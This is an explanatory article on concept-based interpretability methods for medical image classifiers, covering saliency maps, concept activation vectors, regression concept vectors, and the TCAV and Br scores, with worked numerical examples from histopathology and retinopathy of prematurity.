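# Concept-based explanations of medical image classifiers for clinicians

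## What is a concept-based explanation, and why might a clinician want one?

A concept-based explanation of an image classifier describes how much the classifier's output depends on features that specialists can already name. Researchers call these features concepts. Medical examples include the size of cell nuclei, the texture of tissue and the twisting of blood vessels in the retina. Older diagnostic software used measurements chosen by its designers, so anyone could see what went into a result. Deep neural networks replaced much of that software because they performed better, but they start from raw pixels, so those measurements are no longer visible. Concept-based methods are an attempt to recover them.

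Suppose a classifier marks a patch of breast tissue as tumour, and the pathologist wants to know why. The software draws a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions to which the output is most sensitive, and it highlights a cluster of nuclei. A smear of ink at the edge of the slide now looks like an unlikely reason. But the nuclei are large, irregular in outline and coarse in texture, and all three features occupy the same pixels, so even a sharp map can't show which of them changed the score. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) ask the questions that the map leaves open: would the decision change if the tissue held less stroma (the supporting connective tissue), or if the nuclei were larger and less regular in texture?

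### Inside the classifier

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, and a deep network passes that grid through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each class or, for a two-way question, a single number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, using thousands of labelled images, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

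A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, they form a stack of small grids called feature maps, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. A single layer can produce millions of these numbers. Physicians justify a diagnosis by describing the size, shape and aspect of the affected region, but the feature maps aren't labeled with these properties.

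Saliency maps translate some of this back into a picture. One early method, which the book chapter *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes, slides a grey square across the image and records how the score changes as the square hides each part. Another takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel: how much would the output move if this pixel changed slightly? The popular Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, set out the calculation, which has two steps:

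w_k = average over all positions (x, y) of ∂s / ∂A_k(x, y)

heatmap(x, y) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(x, y))

Here s is the score of the class in question and A_k is the k-th feature map. A feature map gets a large weight if raising its values would raise the score. The method then adds the weighted maps and takes the maximum with zero, which discards whatever counts against the class. The feature maps are much coarser than the image, so the software stretches the result to fit, which is one reason the glow has soft edges.

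All of these are post-hoc explanations, computed for a trained network without changing its weights. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts the clinical features first and derives the diagnosis from them. Graziani and colleagues prefer post-hoc methods because a built-in constraint may reduce accuracy, while a post-hoc method leaves accuracy unchanged and works on whatever network is currently best. However, a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate computation, which can be wrong about how the network reached its prediction.

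Explanations can also be local or global. "Nuclear area raised the tumour score of this patch" is a local explanation, true of one image, while "Nuclear area tends to raise the score across the tumour patches" is a global one. Pixel attribution, which gives every pixel a share in the result, is almost necessarily local, because a pixel in one patch is unrelated to the pixel at the same position in the next. Nuclear area means the same thing in every patch, so an analyst can aggregate its influence over a whole class. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, concept attribution replaces 50,176 pixel contributions with perhaps half a dozen, one for each concept. It gets them by finding a direction in the activations (a concept vector) that represents the concept.

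Naming a model's features can help clinicians catch its mistakes. *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes a system for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues analysed in 2015. It performed well, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern was in the data, but only because hospital staff treated asthmatic patients so promptly that fewer of them died. Anyone who had used the score to decide who could wait would have sent the wrong people home. The analysts caught the fault because the model had a feature labelled "asthma", and any doctor who saw that it lowered the predicted risk would have objected.

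### Two clinical tasks

Much of the work in this field concerns either tumours in tissue slides or the retinas of premature infants.

A scanned tissue slide can run to gigapixels. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues note in *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology* that isolated tumour cells can decide a case while filling less than 0.008% of the image. Developers therefore cut the slide into patches and classify each one. Pathologists instead zoom in and out, looking for features such as those in the Nottingham system for grading breast cancer. It has three criteria: how far the tumour still forms tubules, as healthy glandular tissue does; how abnormal the nuclei look (nuclear pleomorphism); and how many cells are dividing. Concept-based studies have relied on the nuclear criterion because it is easy to quantify. Once someone has outlined the nuclei, counting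 pixels gives their area, and standard statistics of the grey levels describe their texture.

These criteria match the classifiers' task less closely than the papers sometimes suggest. Pathologists use Nottingham to grade a cancer they have already found, whereas the classifier predicts whether a patch contains any tumour. The main source of training images for the "breast" classifier in *Concept attribution* is Camelyon, a collection of lymph node sections from breast cancer patients, where tumour means a metastasis. A network could conceivably distinguish metastasis from lymph node tissue without using any of the Nottingham criteria, so it is unclear whether nuclear size and texture affect the output.

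Retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) is an abnormal growth of the retinal vessels in premature infants. According to *Deep Learning Interpretability*, it affects more than 14,000 infants a year in the United States, and about a tenth of them need treatment. If the disease advances far enough, the retina detaches and the child goes blind. Ophthalmologists stage ROP from 0 to 5 and look separately for plus disease, in which the retinal vessels are markedly dilated and tortuous, a warning sign of more severe disease. Pre-plus is the intermediate state, in which the vessels are visibly abnormal but not enough to count as plus.

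Dilation and tortuosity come in degrees, and experts disagree strongly about where to draw the lines between these categories, even though the choice of treatment can depend on them. The labels have the same problem, because the correct answer for each image in the chapter was the majority vote of three expert assessments. A classifier that outputs "plus" for a borderline eye adds one more opinion. If the ophthalmologists also knew that tortuosity, not dilation, had raised the score, they could at least check the tortuosity themselves.

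### What clinicians asked for

Most arguments for explanation in medicine start from clinicians' need to defend their decisions to patients and colleagues. Far fewer researchers have asked clinicians what they would want. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers described an imaginary tool and asked how the clinician would respond to it. In the intensive care version, an alarm warns that a patient is at imminent risk of cardiac arrest, which the doctor had not suspected.

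The clinicians treated an explanation mainly as a way to justify their next step. They wanted to know which variables influenced a prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgement, both for the patient in front of them (local) and for patients in general (global). They would tolerate errors if they could see why the model fell short. Examples of similar past patients, which researchers like as a form of explanation, had little appeal for clinicians with only minutes to act.

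Tonekaboni and colleagues drew three criteria for explanations from the interviews. An explanation should fit the clinical domain, which includes leaving out what the clinician already knows. It should help the clinician decide what to do next, even if that is only to check on the patient or order another test. It should also be consistent, changing noticeably when the prediction changes but not merely because an engineer has altered the model's design.

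These criteria have spread widely, and *Deep Learning Interpretability* applies them to medical imaging, where they deserve some caution. The ten clinicians were a convenience sample who mostly knew machine learning already, none of them was a pathologist, and the imaginary tools worked on vital signs and triage reports, not images. A pathologist at a microscope has more time than an emergency doctor and may well want something else. The criteria are also the researchers' own distillation, and the study did not establish whether meeting them makes clinicians use a tool more.

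Still, they are reasonable things to ask for, and concept attribution clearly seems to meet one of them because its vocabulary comes from the clinical domain. Whether it helps clinicians decide what to do is less certain, though a named feature does give them something to re-examine. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) suggests that physicians may be best served by contrastive explanations, which identify the features that most influenced a result and the values that would have changed it. A heatmap cannot show those values. Consistency has to be tested for any method, and a clinical vocabulary does not guarantee it.

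### Heatmaps on tissue

Saliency maps suit images with one clear subject. If a photograph has a dog in the middle, a viewer can see whether the heatmap covers the dog. A patch of tissue has no single subject but many small instances of several cell types, arranged at several scales, and the evidence for a tumour may lie in most of them or in one. *Explaining decision of model from its prediction* (2021) gives this spread of features as the reason gradient-based maps do poorly in histopathology. Jaume (2021), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, adds that pixel maps are often blurry and ignore the units pathologists think in, such as cells and their arrangement.

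Graziani, Lompech and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumour patches, drew heatmaps for 100 test images that each contained at least one tumour nucleus, and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped with outlines of the different types of nuclei. They did the same with an untrained network with random weights. The trained network's heatmaps overlapped with tumour nuclei no more than the untrained network's did. Different heatmap methods also highlighted different regions, and the differences were larger when the prediction was positive, which is when a pathologist would most want to look.

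The test is limited because the network was right only 80% of the time, and the cut-off for "hot" included an average of 60% of the pixels in the positive images, which is a crude way to look for nuclei. Default settings are also part of the problem. LIME, a method that hides random pieces of the image and measures how the score changes, gives clearer maps if the pieces follow the outlines of nuclei instead of patches of similar colour. This change brings the heatmap somewhat closer to a concept-based explanation by making the nucleus the unit of explanation, but the heatmap still cannot separate a nucleus's size from its texture.

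### Faithful, understandable, useful

An explanation can be faithful, understandable, or useful. It is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes, understandable if a clinician can grasp it and relate it to medical knowledge, and useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

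An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model but impossible for a clinician to read, like a complete printout of its weights. An explanation that is understandable but unfaithful is more dangerous, because it looks like a success. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which clinicians read a mechanism into a heatmap that shows only a correlation, especially when the heatmap agrees with their intuition. Psychologists have found that people become more confident in a hypothesis, even a false one, once someone has given them an explanation for it. So when a pathologist finds a heatmap convincing, that is evidence that the heatmap is understandable, but hardly any evidence that it is faithful.

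Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, make a similar distinction. An explanation has causal validity if altering the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A method can have either without the other, and they argue that clinical trust needs both. Their example of low causability is a map that highlights the edge of the slide. But if the network does depend on the edge of the slide, that map is faithful, and it is the one the hospital most needs to see. Scoring explanations by how well they match the textbook would penalize this map and reward a method that highlights nuclei regardless of what the network uses. Concept-based explanations carry the same risk, because their concepts often come from the textbook.

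An explanation can be faithful and clear without being useful, for example if it tells a pathologist only that the nuclei are large, which she had already seen. An unfaithful explanation might happen to help if it makes her look again at a region she had passed over. Finding out whether an explanation is useful requires comparing clinicians' decisions with and without it. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues left measuring any effect on clinical routine to future work.

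Not everyone agrees that a diagnostic tool needs an explanation. Innani and colleagues report that a European Society for Medical Oncology panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers classed sound reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability as essential, but explainability only as recommended. On that view, a tool that has been proven in clinical trials can be used without an explanation of each prediction. Innani and colleagues themselves hold that explanation is not always required but contributes strongly to trust, especially while a tool is new and the stakes are high.

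## How is a clinical measure found inside a trained network?

A tumour classifier has no output for nuclear size and has not been trained to identify nuclei. But if nuclear size affects the tumour score, the activations between the pixels and the output should contain some information about it. An analyst can look for this information by running images with known nuclear sizes through the network and checking whether the activations predict those sizes.

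Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of single layers to measure how well each layer separated the classes the network was trained to predict. They found that the separation improved steadily with depth. Concept methods use the same kind of probe to look for features that the network was not trained to output.

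### Choosing the concept

Graziani and colleagues set out a workflow in *Concept attribution*, and *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes it at more length. It begins with a question about the classifier, such as whether nuclear size matters to the tumour score. Such questions can come from guidelines such as Nottingham for grading breast cancer, Gleason for grading prostate cancer and RECIST for measuring tumours in radiology. They can also come from written reports and the measurements in older diagnostic software. Clinicians can suggest concepts too, as ophthalmologists did for the retinal vessels.

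The analyst tests some concepts to check that they do not influence the classifier. If a clinician suspects that a watermark at the bottom of the images does, the analyst can test "presence of a watermark" as a concept, and a strong influence would be a reason to retrain the network. Nobody can test every possible concept, so the analyst starts with general ones such as texture and revises the list with the clinicians. The explanation will omit any feature that nobody thinks to test, however much the network depends on it.

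The analyst then asks whether software can measure the concept from the image. If the concept has no obvious formula, the analyst has to collect examples instead.

### Turning it into a number

*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) uses 300 patches of breast tissue from a public collection with more than 21,000 hand-outlined nuclei from several organs. The collection does not label tumour regions, but the method does not need those labels at this stage.

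From the outlines they computed six averages for each patch, starting with nuclear area in pixels. Eccentricity describes how elongated the nucleus is, using an ellipse matched to its outline, and the Euler number counts separate pieces minus holes. The other three are texture statistics that Robert Haralick and colleagues introduced in 1973. To compute them, the software goes through the pairs of neighbouring pixels inside the nuclei, counting each pair in both directions, and works out p(i, j), the share of pairs with grey levels i and j. Then, summing over all grey levels:

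angular second moment (ASM) = Σ p(i, j)²

texture contrast = Σ (i − j)² · p(i, j)

texture correlation = Σ (i − μ)(j − μ) · p(i, j) / σ²

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the grey levels. In a simple example, each pixel of a nucleus is either dark (grey level 0) or light (grey level 1). If the nucleus is dark throughout, the pixels in every pair are identical, so ASM is 1 and texture contrast is 0. If dark and light pixels alternate like a chessboard, every pair of side-by-side pixels has one of each, which gives an ASM of 0.5, a texture contrast of 1 and a texture correlation of −1. If one half is dark and the other light, nearly all neighbours match. ASM is again about 0.5, but texture contrast is close to 0 and texture correlation is close to +1. So ASM separates uniform nuclei from varied ones, and the other two measures help show how the variation is arranged.

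A concept measure is only a proxy for the concept. For example, the mean area of nuclei can be small even when one of them is giant, which a pathologist would notice at once. Automatic segmentation can replace hand-drawn outlines, but its errors affect the measure.

When no formula exists, another model can supply the number. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that matches pictures with text, to score how well each image fits the name of a concept. This saves a lot of annotation, but the score reflects what the model associates with a phrase, which may differ from what a dermatologist or pathologist means by it.

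### Recording the activations

Next, the analyst runs the concept images through the trained network and saves one layer's activations for each image. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues suggest using about 30 or more images. Each row of the resulting table holds one image's activations and its concept measure, if there is one. The remaining steps use this table to find a direction in the layer's activation space.

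### Concept activation vectors

The original method needs only example images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They train a linear classifier to use one layer's activations to separate the two sets, which gives a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is an arrow of length 1, perpendicular to this boundary and pointing towards the striped images. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

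This works well for findings that are either present or absent, such as microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in retinal vessels that doctors look for in diabetic eye disease. Kim and colleagues included microaneurysms among the concepts for a classifier of that disease.

A weakness of this procedure is that it produces a CAV even from two sets of random images, and that CAV is meaningless. One safeguard is to test the linear classifier on images it has not seen. When Kim and colleagues did this layer by layer, accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other complex concepts rose in the deeper layers. They also sorted new images by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. With a CAV for "CEO", the top-ranked striped images showed pinstripes, so the CAV had apparently picked up business clothing from its examples.

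Better examples can prevent some of this. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes pasting patches that contain the concept onto healthy images, and pasting healthy tissue in the same way for the comparison set, so that the two sets differ mainly in the concept and not in signs of editing. The CAV still depends on the example images used to compute it.

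### Why size and texture need a regression

Every nucleus has an area. To build a CAV for "large nuclei", someone has to decide where large begins, and the answer changes the vector. Suppose a layer has just two activations, and the analyst has four patches:

| Patch | Activations | Mean nuclear area (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 20 |
| B | (0, 1) | 10 |
| C | (1, 1) | 30 |
| D | (2, 1) | 50 |

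With a cut-off of 25 pixels, C and D count as large. A classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups then gives the direction (0.707, 0.707), which weights both activations equally. With a cut-off of 40, only D counts as large and the direction becomes (1, 0), so the second activation appears unrelated to size. The network and the patches are the same in both cases. Texture contrast has the same problem because it has no natural cut-off either.

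Graziani and colleagues therefore kept the numbers in their 2018 paper and replaced the classifier with a linear regression:

c(x) = v · Φ(x) + error

Here c(x) is the concept measure of image x, Φ(x) is the list of its activations, and v is the vector to find. The product v · Φ(x) multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. Least squares, the standard method, picks the v that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between v · Φ(x) and c(x). For the four patches, v = (20, 10) fits exactly. For patch D, for example, 20 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 50.

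Dividing v by its length, √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4, gives the unit vector (0.894, 0.447). This is the regression concept vector (RCV), the direction in which the predicted area rises fastest. A step of length 1 in this direction adds 22.4 pixels to the predicted area, compared with 20 along the first activation alone and 10 along the second. A step at right angles to it adds nothing. Regression software usually also fits a constant, which is equivalent to subtracting the averages from the activations and the measures before fitting (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026), but this makes no difference in this example.

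Graziani and colleagues checked the method in 2020 on handwritten digits, where they could predict the result. The numbers of black and white pixels add up to the same total in every image, so the vectors for the two counts should point in opposite directions. The angle between them was 180 degrees.

### Too many activations, too few images

R² measures how well the regression predicts the concept measure:

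R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − mean)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average. R² can be negative on unseen images, because a bad regression can do worse than guessing the average.

The four patches give an R² of 1. Real data rarely fit this well, and a perfect score can mean that there are too few images to determine the vector. If the analyst had only patch C, with activations (1, 1) and an area of 30, then (30, 0), (0, 30), (15, 15) and infinitely many other vectors would all fit perfectly, and the data would give no reason to prefer any of them. The same problem almost always arises in least squares when there are more activations than images.

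Overfitting is a severe problem with medical images. The tumour classifier in the 2018 and 2020 papers is ResNet101, a standard convolutional network. Its first layer produces 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 positions, or about 800,000 numbers per patch, but only 300 patches had outlined nuclei. A regression with that many inputs can match practically any 300 values, including random ones, so R² has to be calculated on images that weren't used to fit the regression. *Deep Learning Interpretability* emphasizes this because statisticians more often report R² for the data they fitted.

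This test gave clear results for digits. In a network trained to distinguish zeros from ones, Graziani and colleagues report an R² of 0.95 for a digit's area and 0.91 for its perimeter, while random numbers in place of a concept measure gave zero or less. The results were weaker for tissue, where nuclear area and the three texture measures had an R² between 0.28 and 0.37 in the first layer and between 0.43 and 0.50 in the last. Eccentricity and the Euler number failed, and Graziani and colleagues dropped both from the later analysis. In the 2018 experiments, the R² of the Euler number averaged almost zero and varied so much between runs that they thought its vectors might be random directions.

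Statisticians have another tool for this, the adjusted R², which lowers the score according to the number of variables:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of images and p the number of activations. The adjustment lowers R² a lot even with far fewer activations. Graziani and colleagues reduced the first layer to 64 numbers per patch, one for each feature map, and got an R² of 0.34 for nuclear area. With n = 300 and p = 64, the fraction is 299/235, or 1.27, and the adjusted R² is 1 − 0.66 × 1.27 = 0.16. The R² for texture contrast fell from 0.24 to 0.04, for ASM from 0.49 to 0.35 and for texture correlation from 0.43 to 0.28.

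The adjustment from 0.34 to 0.16 assumes that R² was measured on the same images used for the fit. If the 0.34 already comes from unseen patches, as the paper's general description implies, the adjustment corrects for overfitting twice and 0.16 is too low. Still, the size of the drop shows that 300 patches are few, even for 64 variables. The formula can't be used in the deeper layers because they have more activations than there are patches.

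The retinopathy data are more adequate in size, with over 2,000 training images of normal and plus eyes. In the first layer of that network, the adjustment lowers the R² for median vessel tortuosity only from 0.59 to 0.58. The paper reports equally small corrections in the deeper layers, but the last of these has 1,024 feature maps, so the formula should lower an R² of 0.67 to about 0.37, not to the reported 0.66. The calculation probably used a different count of images or variables there, so these adjusted figures are weak evidence that the retinal vectors are not overfitted.

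### Pooling over positions

One remedy is to give the regression fewer numbers through global pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average or maximum over all positions. A layer with 64 feature maps then gives 64 numbers instead of 800,000. The two activations in the toy example could be the pooled values of two feature maps.

Apart from the arithmetic, pooling is useful because without it the regression treats the same pattern in the top left and the bottom right of a patch as two unrelated variables. Nuclear area doesn't depend on where the nuclei are, so most of that positional detail is useless for predicting it.

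Graziani and colleagues compared the options for the tumour classifier. These are the R² values for the first and last layers they tested:

| Concept measure | First, unpooled | First, maximum | First, average | Last, unpooled | Last, maximum | Last, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear area | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Texture contrast | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
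| ASM | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Texture correlation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In the last layer, average and maximum pooling both help with every measure, and maximum pooling helps more. Pooling doesn't help in the same way in the early layers, although the paper concludes that it makes the vectors more robust for all concepts. In the first layer, average pooling leaves nothing to predict from, and in the next layer tested, even maximum pooling lowers the score for nuclear area from 0.32 to 0.00. Early feature maps respond to small features such as edges and spots of colour, so averaging over the whole patch probably mixes the nuclei with everything around them. Deeper feature maps respond to larger patterns, and their averages may keep more information about the nuclei.

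On the retinal images, average pooling did well even in the first layer. Across six measures of vessel curvature, tortuosity and width, R² ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 in the first layer and from 0.56 to 0.76 in the last. Maximum pooling was usually somewhat worse in the early layers and about equal in the last. Average pooling may do well early because these images are black-and-white maps of the vessels, with no other tissue to dilute the average. The best way to pool evidently depends on the images and the layer, so an analyst has to compare the options on unseen data.

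### Ridge regression

Pooling does not finish the job. The last layer of ResNet101 has 2,048 feature maps, which is still nearly seven values for every patch. Ridge regression deals with the surplus by adding a penalty on long vectors:

v_ridge = the v that minimises Σ (c(x) − v · Φ(x))² + λ‖v‖²

‖v‖² is the squared length of v, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares. For the analyst who had only patch C, even a tiny penalty makes ridge regression give the direction of (15, 15), the shortest vector that fits. With all four patches and λ = 1, the vector shrinks from (20, 10) to about (17.4, 9.5). The shrinking doesn't matter, since the RCV always has length 1, but the direction also turns slightly, to (0.878, 0.479). This slightly reduces accuracy here, where the data had no noise. With noisy data and too many variables, the penalty is usually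 worth that loss. Analysts choose λ by trying a range of values, which ran from zero to a million in the 2020 paper.

The measured gains are modest. For the tumour classifier, pooling with ridge regression gave an R² of 0.71 for ASM and 0.68 for texture correlation in the last layer, compared with 0.70 and 0.64 for maximum pooling alone. On the retinal images, in one of the earlier layers, the penalty raised the R² of the mean vessel diameter from 0.54 to 0.63 without pooling and from 0.73 to 0.81 with average pooling. But elsewhere the same paper reports 0.80 for that measure and layer with average pooling and no penalty, so most of the improvement from 0.73 to 0.81 could be variation between runs or set-ups. *Deep Learning Interpretability* also concludes that average pooling accounted for most of the improvement on the retinal data and that regularisation (the general name for such penalties)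 added little.

Besides improving R², the penalty is useful because explanations need vectors that still make sense when someone moves the activations along them, and a vector can predict well without having that property. *Pretty Linear Liars* studies this problem and, according to its subtitle, finds that unregularised probes favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

### What a high R² means

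A high R² on unseen images shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts the concept measure. A low R² is harder to interpret because the information may be missing, it may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, pooling may have destroyed it, or 300 patches may be too few to find it.

A high R² also doesn't show that the network learned the information during training. The pixels already contain the size of the nuclei, and an early layer may simply pass it on. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which used similar regressions to look for human chess concepts in a game-playing network, included two controls. The researchers ran the same regression directly on the network's input, to see what the layers had added, and on random targets, to check that the probe could not predict just anything. For nuclei, the equivalent would be to predict their area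 from raw pixels or from an untrained network. If either did almost as well as the trained classifier, an R² of 0.46 would reflect the tissue images rather than what the classifier had learned.

A high R² does not show that the diagnosis depends on the concept. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classes CAVs as probes and warns that probes detect correlations, not causes. Tumour nuclei tend to be large, so a layer that responds to some other sign of tumour would predict nuclear area fairly well without representing nuclear size. A layer may also represent nuclear area accurately while no later layer uses it. Graziani and colleagues note that R² has no link to the final prediction. To find out whether nuclear area affects the tumour score, the analyst has to move the activations along the vector and see whether the score changes. Conceptual sensitivity measures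 this change.

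## How is the influence of a concept on a diagnosis scored?

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the classifier's output changes when one image's activations move along a concept vector. The TCAV score and the Br score each combine the sensitivities of many images into one number for a whole class.

### Sensitivity for one image

Graziani and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of image x as

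S(x) = v · ∂f / ∂Φ(x)

Here f is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1 for a two-way question, v is the concept vector with length 1, and Φ(x) is the list of activations. The term ∂f / ∂Φ(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output rises when each activation rises on its own. The whole product is called a directional derivative. Kim and colleagues introduced it for CAVs, and the formula is the same for RCVs. The software finds the gradient by backpropagation, a procedure also used to train networks, which works backwards from the output and here stops at the chosen layer. One backward pass per image is enough for any number of concepts in that layer, because only v differs between them.

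In the toy example, the unit vector for nuclear area was (0.894, 0.447). Suppose the gradient for patch C is (0.3, −0.2), so that raising the first activation raises the tumour score and raising the second lowers it. Then

S = 0.894 × 0.3 + 0.447 × (−0.2) = 0.268 − 0.089 = 0.179

Moving towards larger nuclei raises both activations, and the first activation's effect on the output outweighs the second's. The explanation for the pathologist would read, "In this patch, larger nuclei would move the output towards tumour."

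A step of 0.1 along the vector adds 2.2 pixels to the predicted mean area and about 0.018 to the tumour score, so a score of 0.60 becomes about 0.62. This estimate only works for small steps, because the gradient changes as the activations move. The sensitivity of 0.179 therefore can't be used to predict how the score would change if the nuclei doubled in size.

A positive sensitivity to nuclear area means that larger nuclei would have raised the patch's tumour score. The patch's own nuclear area doesn't appear in the formula, so even a patch with tiny nuclei and a low tumour score can have a positive sensitivity. The pathologist could easily misread this result as "the classifier called this patch tumour because its nuclei are large", so it helps to show the measured values next to the sensitivities, as *Deep Learning Interpretability* does in its retinal examples.

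Any error in the vector carries over into the sensitivity. In the toy example, the cut-offs of 25 and 40 pixels for "large" gave the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (1, 0). With the same gradient, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.30, a fourfold difference caused entirely by the choice of cut-off. If the gradient were (0.3, −0.4), the sensitivities would be −0.07 and 0.30, and the two explanations would contradict each other.

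The size of a sensitivity also depends on how confident the classifier is. A two-way classifier usually computes a raw score z and converts it to an output between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this function is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. If a concept has the same effect on the raw score in two patches, its sensitivity is therefore about 25 times smaller in a patch with an output of 0.99 than in one with an output of 0.5. A tiny sensitivity can mean that the concept hardly matters or that the output is already close to 0 or 1.

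### The TCAV score

The TCAV score, named after Kim and colleagues' method of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the fraction of a class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

The TCAV score for nuclear size is the fraction of tumour patches in which larger nuclei would raise the tumour score, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A score around 0.5 means that the direction of the effect varies from patch to patch.

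The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.0001 counts as much as 0.5. This keeps a few extreme images from dominating the score. The classifier's confidence doesn't affect it either, because the slope of the logistic function is always positive. The drawback is that sensitivities near zero can change sign after a slight change in the vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the vectors varied less when they were fitted to more examples, but that the TCAV score could remain noisy even with a stable vector if many images had sensitivities near zero at the chosen layer.

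Analysts often rescale the activations before fitting a CAV so that no single activation dominates. In the same experiments, dividing each activation by its largest absolute value made the sensitivities vary more than standardising the activations or leaving them unchanged. An analyst who reports a TCAV score should therefore also report the layer and the rescaling, and ideally how many images had sensitivities close to zero.

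### The Br score

In 2018 Graziani and colleagues proposed the bidirectional relevance score, or Br, because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities. The formula is

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

where μ is the mean sensitivity over the images and σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying by R² reduces the score of a badly fitted vector. Dividing by σ reduces the score when the sensitivities are scattered, on the principle that similar images should have similar explanations. The sign shows the direction: with tumour as the positive class, a positive Br means that more of the concept raises the tumour score on average.

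The two scores can disagree. Suppose three tumour patches have sensitivities to nuclear area of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. One of the three is positive, so the TCAV score is 1/3, which suggests that larger nuclei tend to lower the tumour score. But the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.346. With an R² of 0.5, Br before any scaling is

0.5 × (0.1 / 0.346) = 0.14

which suggests that larger nuclei tend to raise it. Both calculations are correct. Larger nuclei would slightly lower the score in two patches and raise it a lot in the third, and neither summary conveys that. A plot of the individual sensitivities would.

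Graziani and colleagues present Br as adding information about magnitude. It does so within a concept, since the one large value outweighed the two small ones here. Between concepts, however, the magnitude cancels out, because multiplying every sensitivity by 100 multiplies μ and σ equally. Take two hypothetical concepts, each with an R² of 0.5:

| | Sensitivities | Mean | Standard deviation | Unscaled Br |
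|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 5.5 |
| Concept B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Concept B has about 36 times as much effect on the output as A, but A gets the higher Br because its effect is so uniform. Br depends more on how consistently a concept shifts the output in one direction than on the size of the shift. A clinician who reads Br as "importance" could rank the concepts in the wrong order.

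The same division inflates Br when the spread is very small. If concept A's sensitivities were 0.0109, 0.0110 and 0.0111, its Br would rise from 5.5 to 55 with no change in its mean effect. If all three were identical, σ would be zero and Br would be infinite, as Graziani and colleagues point out.

Another problem is that a negative R² reverses the sign of Br, so a concept that raises the tumour score appears to lower it. Calculating Br only for concepts whose vectors work on unseen images would avoid this.

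### Dividing by the largest score

Unscaled Br has no upper limit, so Graziani and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest absolute value among them. The scaled scores lie between −1 and 1. In the example above, A becomes 1 and B becomes 0.18.

Dividing by the largest absolute score always gives some concept a score of 1 or −1, whatever the concepts are. A concept tested alone will therefore always score 1 or −1. Suppose an analyst tests nuclear area, texture contrast and eccentricity and finds unscaled scores of 0.14, −0.07 and 0.02. After scaling they are 1, −0.5 and 0.14, and nuclear area looks decisive. If the analyst then adds a fourth concept, such as the amount of stain, with an unscaled score of −1.4, the scaled score for nuclear area falls to 0.1, even though the network, the patches and the vector haven't changed.

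Graziani and colleagues suggest that a score near 1 or −1 counts as large if the list of concepts is reasonably long. A longer list makes it more likely that at least one concept has a strong effect, but doesn't guarantee it. They also propose comparing the Br scores of different networks to see whether the same diagnostic factors matter in each. The signs of the scores and the order of the concepts can be compared this way, but the sizes of the scores can't, because each network's scores are divided by a different number. Publishing the unscaled scores alongside the scaled ones would largely solve these problems.

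### Testing a score against chance

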